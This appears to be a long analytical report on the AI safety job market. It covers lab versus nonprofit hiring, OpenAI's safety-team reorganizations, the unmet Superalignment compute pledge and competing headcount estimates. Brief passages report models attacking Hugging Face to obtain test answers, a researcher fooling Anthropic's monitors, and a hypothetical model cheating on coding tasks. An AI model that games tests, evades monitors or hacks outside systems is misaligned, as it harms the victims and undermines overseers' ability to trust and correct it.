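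The Residency complicates both sides' arguments. No safety employer loses anyone when a physics professor starts working on safety. Her university loses a teacher, at least for a while, but that doesn't hurt AI safety unless she was also supervising students who wanted to work on it. If six months is enough to turn a senior physicist into a senior safety researcher, the shortage should ease faster than critics expect. Anthropic argues that choosing good research questions is increasingly the hard part, and that senior people in other fields already know how to do that. Applications for the round closed on November 22, so there are no results yet.

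Anthropic also recruits outside technical fields. Its *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* position pays between $100,000 and $167,000 for four months and is open to people with doctorates, or equivalent research experience, in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law. Fellows test and improve the company's model, Claude, in their own fields, which may or may not count as safety work. Policy institutes that want the same lawyers and economists will find it hard to match that pay.

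*Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), by the economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, is the best-known research on what happens when professors leave for industry. They found more than 200 AI professors who left North American universities for companies between 2004 and 2018, including some who kept part of their university post. They then looked at whether students from the affected universities founded AI startups, and how much money those startups raised.

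Students from universities that had lost AI professors founded fewer AI startups and raised less funding. The effect was clearest when the professor had tenure, worked on deep learning or came from a top university. Gofman and Jin checked whether other problems at the university or in its city could explain the result, and thought this unlikely. The best-fitting explanation was that the students had learned less about AI.

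If the same thing happens in AI safety, a lab that hires a professor reduces the supply of researchers several years later, and the nonprofits that would have hired her students won't know they lost candidates. But Gofman and Jin studied AI in general, in a period when few professors worked on safety. They also measured startups, which are a poor guide to how many students become good safety researchers. A professor who joins a lab may also train people there, as the labs' fellowship mentors do, and a count of her former university's students would leave those people out.

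### Bengio's appeal to lab employees

Bengio (2026) published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* on October 8, 2026, as an appeal to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He wrote that for years he had played down the risks of AI because he needed to believe that his own research was harmless. After ChatGPT came out he could no longer do so, and he decided to devote his life to reducing the risks.

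He said he wasn't judging people who stay at the labs and granted that they have real reasons to stay, above all that they have far more information and resources than the public and can use them to do good. But he asked them to think honestly about whether they want to be part of an effort that may be pushing humanity toward disaster. He thought safety work at the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

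Bengio also rejected the reasons that company leaders give for continuing: pressure from shareholders and rivals, the need for the United States to get ahead of China, and each company's claim that only it would use the most advanced AI morally. He thinks no country or company is ready to build such AI safely, and he didn't expect governments to regulate it well enough in time. He quoted Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned from Anthropic, on colleagues who accepted the race as inevitable and tried to make their own part of it as safe as they could.

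Bengio turned to the job market only at the end. In 2025 he had founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, and he said there was a plan to secure billions more. "What we and others like us lack is time, and people like you", he told lab employees. He was recruiting, so a successful appeal would help his own organization, though that doesn't make him wrong. He was open about this interest, and he had changed the direction of his own career before asking others to.

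His appeal supports Barnes's complaint in one respect, since both run nonprofits that say they have the money but lack the people. But most of his argument doesn't depend on a shortage. Even if senior safety researchers were plentiful, he would presumably still want them to leave companies he thinks are endangering everyone. He also didn't discuss what would happen if a lab's most worried employees all left. The lab would still be building its next model, with fewer people inside to object.

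LawZero may not help the auditors much either. It builds AI, so it needs many of the same researchers and engineers as the labs, and a lab employee who moves there is no more available to METR than before. It is also rich by nonprofit standards. At the middle of METR's current salary range, $200 million would pay about 500 researchers for a year, before any computing costs. If LawZero spends on that scale, other nonprofits could be bidding for staff against it as well as the labs.

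### Whether labs make better use of the same people

Defenders of lab hiring can accept that labs take people from nonprofits and still think the field benefits. If a researcher does twice as much good with a lab's computing power and internal systems, her move is a net gain for the field despite the loss to her old employer.

This argument is convincing for some jobs. After the METR researcher fooled Anthropic's monitors, only Anthropic's staff could fix them. But the same episode is also evidence against moving all safety staff into labs. METR's own researcher found the weakness, and METR could publish the finding as an independent organization. Barnes told Business Insider that she had realized the need for such an organization while at OpenAI. Outside researchers' access depends on the labs' consent, which the labs could withdraw. New laws might secure that access, and the Massachusetts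 bill would give auditors early access to models and the power to question the companies.

An equally good researcher is probably also worth more to an organization that has fewer of them. One more may help a little at a lab that already has 50 strong safety researchers, but at METR she might make it possible to study another company or another kind of risk. Barnes has pointed out that labs' arguments that their models are safe are getting more complicated and depend increasingly on details of how the models were trained. A few people who understand those details could let an outside evaluator check much of what it would otherwise have to take on trust.

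Nobody has measured this. Shah's warning that a team can grow too fast also applies to METR. If 100 researchers moved from the labs to a nonprofit with 35 staff, nobody there would be free to manage them. The argument is strongest for moving a handful of senior people, and it barely applies to the hundreds of engineers who work on safeguards inside products.

### Whether slow hiring is to blame

Another reply is that independent organizations lose candidates because they hire slowly. METR's process can include a coding test, take-home work tests, technical and behavioral interviews, and an in-person work trial. A candidate with an offer from a lab may not wait that long. METR also had no dedicated recruiter until it had about 20 staff, while labs have recruiting departments.

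METR seems to have noticed the problem. Its general expression of interest form, first posted in January 2023, describes an ideal trial period of one to four weeks, but its careers page now says trials typically last about two days. METR also pays candidates for work tests and trials, so people who can't afford to work for free can still apply. But it doesn't appear to publish how many candidates drop out or turn down its offers, so outsiders can't tell how many researchers a faster process would have brought in.

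The shortage causes some of the slowness in hiring. Senior researchers have to design the work tests and judge the answers, which takes time away from testing models. A bad hire also does more damage in a team of 35 than in a company of thousands, so METR has good reason to be careful. Better recruiting could win METR some of the candidates who now give up halfway through. It would help the UK AI Security Institute much less, because even an offer made within a week could still be £100,000 a year below Anthropic's.

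## OpenAI's reorganizations: lost safety capacity or integration into research

OpenAI has broken up several safety teams but moved nearly all their staff to other teams, which limits the chance for nonprofits that can't outbid the labs to recruit them. Critics think the company lost much of its ability to do safety work in these reorganizations, while OpenAI says it has put safety staff closer to the people who build the models.

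| Date | Change | People affected | Where they went |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | End of Superalignment | About 25 | Other teams, mainly in research |
| October 2024 | End of AGI Readiness | Not published | Economists to the chief economist, the rest to various teams |
| February 2026 | End of Mission Alignment | 7 | Other teams |
| July 2026 | Merger of safety and research | Not published | Same teams under a new boss |
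| July–August 2026 | Preparedness split up, or only its head replaced | Not published | A leader for each risk area, under the head of safety |

There is no good public evidence that any of these changes cost a safety researcher a job.

### Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist. The team was to find ways to control AI smarter than people, which OpenAI admitted it couldn't yet do. The company promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI smarter than themselves.

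By then the team had effectively lost Sutskever, one of its leaders. He sat on the board that fired Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in November 2023. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the staff rebelled, Altman came back, and Sutskever never returned to work. OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. The company then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

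Those 25 people kept their jobs, but other safety staff were quitting. Kahn counted at least six, besides the two leaders, who had recently left various teams. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that August that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of AGI and only about 16 were left. He thought those who had left were "just people sort of individually giving up" and hadn't coordinated.

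Kokotajlo gave these numbers four months after leaving OpenAI, and he chose whom to count. If he was roughly right, though, the resignations reduced OpenAI's safety capacity far more than the reorganization did. OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 a year later, so by his count the share working on AGI safety fell from about 4% to about 1%. Other employers could try to recruit the 14 or so people who left, but the 25 reassigned people were no easier to hire than before.

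Until mid-2024, people leaving OpenAI also had a strong reason to keep quiet. Kahn reported that OpenAI made them sign agreements under which they could lose their vested equity for criticizing the company, or even for mentioning the clause. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that he was embarrassed by it. NDTV reported that at the end of July, OpenAI told US senators it wouldn't enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they bound both sides. So we can't infer that people who left before that summer and said nothing were happy with how OpenAI treated its safety teams.

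### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage was OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness. He and his team studied how prepared the company and the rest of the world were for AGI, and he reported the gaps to executives and the board. He resigned in October 2024 after six years, and OpenAI closed the team.

Brundage said in his farewell message that the economic research group, until recently part of his team, would move under Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist. Others would go to various teams, though Fortune (2024) noted that he didn't say which. The economists may have continued the same research, but a job under a chief economist is less likely to have safety as its main purpose. A reorganization can therefore take people out of the safety job market without anyone changing employer.

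Brundage wanted to publish more freely and thought he could do more good at a nonprofit. He also said that no frontier lab, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI. But he told his colleagues that OpenAI needed employees who cared about its mission, and that they should speak up when they disagreed.

Some of the projects from Brundage's team went to Mission Alignment, a new team under Joshua Achiam that Altman had announced in September 2024. About 16 months after Brundage left, OpenAI closed that team too and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist".

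Despite its name, Mission Alignment doesn't seem to have been an alignment research team. Platformer described its purpose as promoting OpenAI's stated mission to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. TechCrunch, in a passage that Ftrain quoted, said the team explained the mission to the public and to OpenAI's employees. Its closure is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI cut back on alignment research, and some of the seven jobs may not have been safety jobs.

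The repeated moves probably still did some harm. A project that went from AGI Readiness to Mission Alignment had to move to a third team in less than a year and a half. Achiam left in the summer of 2026. Researchers who want to spend five years on one problem will notice this when they choose an employer.

OpenAI also closed Superalignment and AGI Readiness right after their leaders left. In that respect, the teams were as fragile as Bowman's university group. OpenAI may have wanted to close them anyway, or there may have been nobody else with the standing to run them.

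### The merger of safety and research

The July 2026 changes affected more people. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in the new position of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had been head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. According to Stan, his work had covered model alignment as well as tests for dangerous capabilities.

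Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head while the company looked for a permanent one. By mid-August an OpenAI spokesperson was calling her "our head of safety", so the company may have filled the job from within. If so, the summer's most senior safety vacancy didn't create a job for an outsider, though Jain's promotion may have opened a more junior post.

No team closed in the merger, and nobody reported layoffs, but several other senior people left that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, along with Heidecke and Achiam. One of its sources called the executive departures overall, which included the chief revenue officer's, an overdue clearing out of underperformers. That may be true of some who left, but the source didn't single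 out the safety staff.

Axios also relayed a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganization. The company was dealing with the Hugging Face break-in at the same time.

### Two accounts of the Preparedness team

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023 to check models for catastrophic risks before release. Its first head, the MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, led it until July 2024, when the company moved him to another role in its research organization, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the job in early 2025 to become what he called an intern on a healthcare AI team. OpenAI hired another head of preparedness in early 2026. By August that year, Dylan Scandinaro, the last known head, no longer held the title.

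The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had by then disbanded the team, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI president Greg Brockman said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. The company also described the change as streamlining before its planned stock market listing.

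An OpenAI spokesperson then denied the central claim, telling Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all of whom reported to Jain.

Engadget went further in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), apologizing for its original story and saying it understood that Scandinaro's departure from the top job was the only change. Constantin left her original article in place beneath the denial and noted that the Financial Times hadn't withdrawn its report.

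The two accounts are closer than the headlines suggest. In both, each major risk has its own senior leader and the work continues. Although Engadget left the phrase "staff cuts" in its corrected article, Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job. The accounts differ on whether the people under those leaders are still a team. Outsiders would need organization charts from before and after the reorganization to settle that, and they might still disagree about what counts as a team.

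The post of head of preparedness may have disappeared, since OpenAI's statement didn't mention a new one. If nobody has replaced Scandinaro, the most junior person responsible for every catastrophic risk is now Jain, who also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety work.

After Candela stepped down in 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson said that preparedness work was spread across multiple teams. The August 2026 arrangement may therefore be a return to that earlier one, after a few months in which the company again had someone in charge of all preparedness work.

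### Why safety staff might belong with the researchers

The best argument for integration is that it lets safety researchers catch problems earlier. Suppose a model learns to cheat on coding tasks because of a flaw in its training. A safety researcher who works with the training group could spot the flaw in the first week, when the group can still fix it with little work. A separate team that receives the finished model shortly before launch can ask for a delay or add a monitor to catch the cheating, but it can't easily retrain the model.

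Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* quoted Chen making a version of this argument in July 2026. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Altman and Brockman similarly answered Leike's criticisms in 2024 by saying they wanted a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing, with more attention to models in development and less to theories about how to control future ones.

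Some AI safety experts share the executives' view. Two weeks after Leike and Sutskever left, several experts, speaking anonymously, told The Information that separating Superalignment from the rest of research may have been a mistake from the start, partly because it can set the two groups against each other. Google DeepMind's safety researchers have also found it useful to work closely with the people who build Gemini.

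Integration might even help safety researchers get computing power. A separate team has to apply for it and compete with every other group, whereas safety researchers inside a large training project can run some experiments as part of that project, and their boss has a bigger budget.

But the argument holds only if staff keep working on safety after they move, and two of Preparedness's heads did not. Mądry reportedly moved to AI reasoning, which mainly makes models more capable, and Candela moved to healthcare. Both stayed at OpenAI but left the safety job market. It is not known how many of Superalignment's 25 members also moved to non-safety work within the company. If half of them went to ordinary product research, calling the change integration would be misleading.

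### Why safety staff might need their own team

The case for a separate safety team starts with the conflict of interest facing leaders who both build a model and judge whether it is safe, since they have a reason to be lenient. Glaese's new position combines these responsibilities. She may handle the conflict well, but a tester who finds a serious problem two days before a launch now reports, indirectly, to someone who is also responsible for research.

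Palazzolo wrote in May 2024 that Superalignment was meant to act as a check on the researchers developing OpenAI's AI. Leike complained that the company gave the team too few resources and too little say to do so. After the team's researchers joined the organization they were supposed to check, they could still raise objections, but they no longer had a boss whose main job was to press those objections.

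A single team can also see how risks combine. The models that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get the answers to a test, and they could hack well enough to get them. A cybersecurity specialist might have known that the models could hack, and an alignment researcher might have known that they cheated, without either seeing how dangerous the combination was. Constantin thought the main change was the loss of this overall view.

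The argument is good, but the attack is weak evidence for it. By all accounts, the Preparedness team still existed when the models broke out, so having one wasn't enough to prevent the attack.

OpenAI also has other ways to oversee safety as a whole. In early 2025 it put its Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee, in charge of deciding which risks needed safeguards. Agarwal chaired the group at the time, on a one-year term. Above it is the board's safety and security committee. The Information pointed out in 2024 that this committee was a poor check on Altman because he was one of its four members, who made up half the board. He left the committee that September.

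Committees like these could do some of a separate team's work, since they can compare reports from different specialists and block a launch. But they can't run many experiments of their own, and they depend on the specialists to tell them which risks to consider.

An article in Lawfare argued that the 2024 resignations were strong evidence against OpenAI. People like Leike and Kokotajlo said that AI was deadly serious, yet they were leaving perhaps the best place to do something about it. If they were honest, the article argued, they would not have left unless OpenAI had clearly given up on supporting safety work.

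That is too strong, since Leike found a nearly identical job at Anthropic within weeks. He could have left because he thought he could do safety work better elsewhere, even if he didn't think it was hopeless at OpenAI. Kokotajlo's decision is more convincing evidence, because he refused to sign the exit agreement when he thought refusing would cost him his equity.

### What happened to the 20% pledge

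Superalignment is the best test of whether separate teams protect their budgets, because it had a public promise of computing power and a co-founder in charge. A half-dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI set the team's budget each quarter like any other group's, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra graphics chips between budgets.

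*OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation in which four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said that it actually got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. One researcher said that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest machines, which had the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers thought the better hardware was going to work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

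Tech Brew noted that the investigation relied heavily on private documents, including notes by Dario Amodei, who now runs OpenAI's main rival. But Amodei left OpenAI years before Superalignment existed, so the figure for its computing power didn't come from him. The figure also fits what Kahn's sources said two years earlier, although the two groups of sources may overlap.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on how the 20% was meant to be calculated, which the company never told the team, according to one of Kahn's sources. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, a team with 1% to 2% would have been on schedule in 2024, and OpenAI would owe the remaining 14% to 17% in the year ending July 2027.

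OpenAI could easily provide that now, because the pledge covered a share of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, and it has far more today. But probably no researcher who joined the team in 2023 understood the offer that way.

In the summer of 2024, US senators asked OpenAI in a letter, which the Office of Senator Schatz published, whether it would keep the pledge. They asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it didn't plan to, what percentage it was actually devoting to safety work. OpenAI replied that it was upholding the commitment, which it said had always covered safety work across the whole company. Altman repeated the pledge publicly the next day.

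This is an implausible reading of the original promise, which OpenAI made while announcing one particular team. Murati also reportedly dismissed the promise as unrealistic instead of telling Leike that other teams were getting the rest. The broader version does suit an integrated company better, since safety work can take place anywhere in it, but it is almost impossible to check. If a training run makes a model both more useful and less likely to deceive people, OpenAI could count all, half or none of it as safety. The company doesn't appear to have published any figures.

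So having a separate team didn't secure the budget. The team's influence seems to have depended on Sutskever. Kahn's sources said he was the only member with enough political capital to argue successfully for computing power, and five of them said the problems got worse after the fight over Altman's firing. Another said the shortage had existed from the beginning. On either account, having an ally near the top mattered more than being a separate team, which lends some support to putting safety under a powerful research executive.

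Having a separate team did make the shortfall visible, because its members knew what OpenAI had promised them and what they got, and they could tell reporters. If the same 25 people had been spread over ten research groups, each person using some of their group's chips, nobody could have said that the total was 1% or 2%.

The pledge affected the job market even though the computing power never came. Leike told The New Yorker that it was "a pretty effective retention tool". It gave researchers who might have gone to a university or a nonprofit a reason to stay at OpenAI, and thezvi was angriest that people made decisions based on an offer the company had volunteered. After this, a sensible candidate would ask a lab for its current computing budget and give little weight to its plans.

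### Safety jobs after the changes

OpenAI is still recruiting for safety work, which one would not expect if it had been winding that work down. Early in 2026 it hired a new head of preparedness, after spreading that work across several teams for a period. In April, two months after closing Mission Alignment, it announced its Safety Fellowship. It also advertises jobs for researchers in agent safety and frontier risk mitigation at some of the highest salaries in the field, and the frontier risk mitigation job sounds close to what Preparedness did.

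This is decent evidence that OpenAI still wants safety researchers. It doesn't show whether their number has grown, since some of the new hires may only replace people who left. The fellowship offers only temporary places, so it can't make up for the loss of experienced staff. No public data track OpenAI's safety vacancies over time, so we also can't compare the months before and after each reorganization.

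The new jobs also differ from the old ones. Superalignment worked on AI that didn't exist yet, while the agent safety job involves learning from incidents that have already happened, which Altman and Brockman said in 2024 they wanted to do more of. An engineer from outside the field may now find it easier to get hired at OpenAI, while a theorist who would have suited Superalignment may have to look elsewhere. Nonprofits and universities could benefit if they have the money to hire theorists.

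Experienced people have other reasons to hesitate. The Preparedness team has had at least three heads in three years. In October 2026 OpenAI also fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests above safety, and OpenAI defended its decision. Because of this record, OpenAI may have to pay more to fill a senior safety post, and some of the best candidates won't apply at any salary.

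### Google's moves in both directions

Google moved its Responsible AI teams into DeepMind in 2024 for much the same reason Chen gave for OpenAI's merger two years later. In the same month that OpenAI was defending deeper integration, Google was preparing to move a responsibility team out of DeepMind and closer to its lobbyists. People at Google worried about the team's independence too, although it was moving away from the model builders. Staff whose job is to find problems face drawbacks whether they report to researchers or to lobbyists.

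DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team works closely with the Gemini teams but has kept its own name and members. People who want to specialize in safety still have a team to join, and outsiders know roughly how big it was in 2024. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published even a rough figure for its safety staff.

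## What share of safety workers the labs employ

How much a lab's decision affects other employers depends on how many safety staff the labs already have. Suppose 535 people do technical safety work outside the labs, and the labs expand their safety teams by 20%, hiring only from that group. If the labs started with 85 safety staff, they take 17 people, about 3% of the outside workforce. If they started with 373, they take about 75, or 14%. Most nonprofits could cope with the smaller loss, but the larger one would leave some of them unable to do their work.

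Both starting figures come from counts that people made within about six months of each other.

### Olson's count of lab staff

Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, based her March 2026 remark about the transatlantic flight on what she called a rough estimate of the companies' staffing. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short commentary on her column, she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees in total, so about 3.4% of their staff worked on safety.

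That percentage is the share of lab employees who work on safety, not the share of safety workers whom labs employ. Still, the labs could probably change the market easily, because doubling their safety staff would add only a few percent to their total headcount. The 373 new posts would be more than ten times METR's entire staff.

Mentat points out that Olson didn't define a safety role, and lists her counting method as undisclosed. Alignment research, red-teaming, policy, and trust and safety (which deals with everyday abuse of a product) are different jobs. METR, for example, isn't trying to hire people who shut down scammers' chatbot accounts, though that work is useful. If the 373 includes many people like that, it exaggerates the labs' share of the staff nonprofits want.

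The companies in the total also differ greatly in size of safety team. Reports have put xAI's team at two or three people and OpenAI's at about 200. If those numbers are part of the 373, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have only about 170 between them. That is hard to reconcile with Shah's impression in early 2025 that Anthropic's safety team was probably substantially larger than his own, and that OpenAI's had only ever been about the same size as his. OpenAI may have hired many people since then, but the 200 probably also includes kinds of work that Shah wasn't counting.

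Closing xAI's safety team would have no noticeable effect on other employers, but changes at OpenAI could. Three days after Olson's column came out, there were reports that OpenAI planned to nearly double its total headcount in 2026. If it had 200 safety staff and wanted to keep them at the same share of its workforce, it would need almost 200 more that year.

### McAleese's count of the field

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) covers the labs and the rest of the field. It lists 70 organizations that do or did technical safety work and estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each. The first version, from September 2025, put the total at 620 active FTEs, and a revised version puts it at 604. He had estimated about 300 in 2022.

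He found organizations with Google's AI tool Gemini Deep Research, then went through their websites himself. He estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and called the final figure for each organization an intuitive guess.

McAleese estimated that Anthropic had 40 FTEs, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. Those 85 are 14% of the 620, and also 14% of the revised total. Adding the five FTEs he listed for Meta hardly changes the share, and his list doesn't include xAI. On these figures, the three labs employ about as many technical safety people as the UK AI Security Institute (50) and METR (31) combined.

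McAleese's figures for the labs look low. A year earlier, Google DeepMind had given a range of 30 to 50 people for its AGI safety team, and one reader told McAleese that the team had more than 40 by 2025. Another reader was surprised that the numbers for Google DeepMind and Anthropic were so small. McAleese said he had relied partly on the labs' research agendas and papers, and had counted teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He acknowledged that he might have missed people because the companies were growing so fast, and that including staff who sometimes work on safety could raise the total significantly.

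An engineer who builds misuse filters and never publishes a paper would be hard to find this way, as would most people in Google's many other teams that now work on severe risks.

His figure for OpenAI is close to Kokotajlo's, who thought in August 2024 that about 16 people there were still working on the safety of AGI. So 15 and 200 could both be reasonable figures for OpenAI, if the first is the number of people researching how to control very capable AI and the second is the number who do anything OpenAI calls safety.

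### Combining the two counts

McAleese's count of 620 includes 85 lab staff, leaving 535 people elsewhere. Replacing those 85 with Olson's 373 gives a field of 908, 41% of whom work at the labs.

This is an illustration, not an estimate, because the two counts differ in date, in the labs they cover and in how they define safety work. The dates matter least. McAleese fitted a growth rate of 21% a year to his technical figures. If the outside organizations grew at that rate for the six months between the counts, the labs' share would be 39% instead of 41%. The difference in which labs are covered also matters little, since xAI adds so few people.

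The definitions matter far more, because McAleese's 620 are all technical staff, while Olson's 373 may include policy staff. McAleese made a separate list of 45 organizations that work on AI policy, governance and advocacy, with 489 FTEs, including ten each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If Olson did count policy staff, his figure should be compared with both lists together, which lowers the labs' share to 27%.

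| Calculation | Lab staff | Whole field | Labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's technical list | 85 | 620 | 14% |
| The same list with Olson's lab figure | 373 | 908 | 41% |
| Both of McAleese's lists with Olson's lab figure | 373 | 1,377 | 27% |
| Technical list with Olson's lab figure, if McAleese missed a third to a half of outside staff | 373 | about 1,180 to 1,440 | 26% to 32% |

The two labs on the policy list have only 4% of its FTEs. One reader complained that the list omits Anthropic, which has policy staff, so the true share is certainly higher. But the largest employers on the list are the European AI Office, with 50 FTEs, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research nonprofit, with 40. Unless the labs have far more policy staff than anyone has suggested, a hiring freeze at one of them would make little difference to someone looking for a job in AI policy.

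### Readers' objections to McAleese's figures

The last row of the table comes from complaints that McAleese missed people outside the labs. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI told him that he had counted the people who work at AI safety organizations, which leaves out academics who work on safety without using the label. McAleese agreed that he was using that count as a stand-in for the number of people who work on AI safety. The researcher also said that the center had about 18 technical FTEs, while McAleese had listed ten.

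The same reader noticed that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that describe their work as AI safety. Another reader thought dozens more organizations were doing at least some safety work. McAleese said he hadn't come across the ones this reader named and would add them.

Another objection was that his estimate of the number of technical safety researchers in 2016 had more than doubled, from fewer than 50 in his 2022 estimate to more than 100 in his 2025 figures. If he is still missing people, the reader suggested, the true number today could be 50% to 100% higher than his count. Applying that correction only to the 535 people outside the labs gives the 26% to 32% in the table.

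McAleese's partial answer was that he had added more organizations but had also simplified his method, and now assumed that every organization had always been its current size. That assumption explains some of the upward revision, so the undercount may be smaller than the reader feared. It also means that his graphs can't be used to tell whether the labs' share has grown. For example, they give Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded.

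McAleese also overcounted some workers. He listed one nonprofit twice, with ten FTEs in one row and 40 in the other, and said he would remove the duplicate. In his policy count, he included 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research center at Cambridge, but someone from the center said that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks from very advanced AI.

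Some of these corrections matter more to the job market than others. Most of the missing academics could probably work at a lab or a nonprofit, so leaving them out makes the labs look more dominant than they are. Researchers at a Chinese state institute are less likely to be candidates for jobs in Berkeley or London, so a count of the people employers there compete for could reasonably exclude many of them.

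### The labs' share of openings

Job seekers care more about vacancies than about how many people already have jobs, and Zurek's job-board data give a rough idea of the labs' share of vacancies. She identified 645 of the board's 3,654 postings as coming from frontier labs, which is 18% of all postings and 38% of those she could assign to a type of employer. The labs' share of the whole board is probably closer to 18%, because frontier labs are easy to identify and few of their postings are likely to be among the unclassified ones.

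That board includes information security jobs, and it misses the posts that labs fill with their own engineers. Still, a hiring freeze at every frontier lab at once would have removed just under one in five of the board's advertisements, although for many technical candidates those were the best-paid ones.

### Anthropic's share of experienced people

Headcounts also give the same weight to a new graduate as to a researcher with ten years' experience, though nonprofits have much more trouble finding experienced researchers. The most dramatic claim about where the best people work comes from Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that provides an online forum and a conference venue for people worried about AI. He said in a 2026 online discussion that, weighted by talent, Anthropic employs more than half of the safety people in effective altruism. Effective altruism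 is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of AI safety's early researchers and funders came from it.

Habryka guessed that Anthropic employs around 55% of safety workers. He said he had made spreadsheets over the years and run the number past other people. When he simply listed organizations with full-time safety staff, Anthropic's share came out substantially above half, but he thought that was an overcount. He gave the estimate while arguing that effective altruists and Anthropic's leadership overlap enormously, in reply to someone who had objected to lumping them together.

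Habryka doesn't appear to have published the spreadsheets or the weights, so nobody else can check the result. The person he was arguing with doubted it, especially if it included people in non-technical work, as Habryka intended. Elsewhere in the discussion, he said that an additional generalist, founder or communicator seemed much more valuable to him than an additional technical researcher. Many people, including technical employers such as METR, would choose different weights.

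His figure also covers only the effective altruism movement, not the whole field. By McAleese's numbers, Anthropic has about 6% of technical safety staff. To make up half of the field's talent, each of its 40 people would have to match 14 or 15 people elsewhere, which is absurd. Habryka must have been using a much higher number for Anthropic, a much smaller field, or both. A higher number is easy to believe because the company's fellowship alone may have given it about 70 full-time safety staff by late 2026. Many safety researchers also have no connection to effective altruism, and leaving them out raises Anthropic's share.

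Barnes has offered a list that is easier to check. It names 30 people at Anthropic who, as far as she knew, had already spent years on technical safety work before they joined. She expected to be wrong about two or so, and thought there were probably about 30 more who were less clear examples or whom she was unsure of. She made the list from memory, so the real number could be higher. But not everyone on it still has a safety job in the usual sense. Jared Kaplan, for example, is a co-founder of Anthropic whose responsibilities go well beyond safety.

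By her account, 21 of the 30 had worked on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or both. Their moves increased Anthropic's share of experienced people but left the labs' combined share unchanged. So if Anthropic stopped hiring, its rivals might benefit more than the nonprofits would.

Barnes was answering a suggestion that METR, too, had used up a lot of the community's talent. She said only two or three of its employees had held full-time technical safety jobs before joining. Another participant disagreed and named 14 METR employees, including Barnes, who had been around AI safety for years. Barnes replied that most of them had been students, had worked in grantmaking or policy, or had never held a full-time technical safety job.

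Both counts covered the same people at an organization of about 30, and one was roughly five times the other. Her stricter definition is better for judging whether METR took researchers from other technical teams, and the looser one is better for judging whether those people would have worked on safety anyway, as several of them probably would have.

### A count that would settle it

McAleese's count of the whole field appears to be the latest published. A better count would use the same definitions and date for every employer. It would list FTEs separately for alignment and interpretability research, dangerous-capability testing, safeguards engineering and policy, and keep trust and safety staff out of those groups. It would also include the number of people in each group with at least, say, three years of full-time safety experience.

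The labs could supply most of these numbers from their personnel records, though managers would have to estimate how staff with mixed jobs divide their time. Independent organizations would have to report in the same way, because the labs' share can't be calculated without a total for the whole field.

Someone other than the labs would have to define who counts as a safety worker. A company that wants to look responsible will prefer a broad definition, and OpenAI could probably defend any count from 15 to 200.

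## Whether lab hires add people to the field or move them

When a lab hires a safety researcher away from a nonprofit, the field gains one person if the nonprofit replaces her with someone new to safety, such as a physicist, and nobody if it leaves her post empty. The effect of lab hiring on the size of the field therefore depends on how often labs hire people who already work on safety, and how often those people's old employers replace them with newcomers.

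### A model of the vacancy chain

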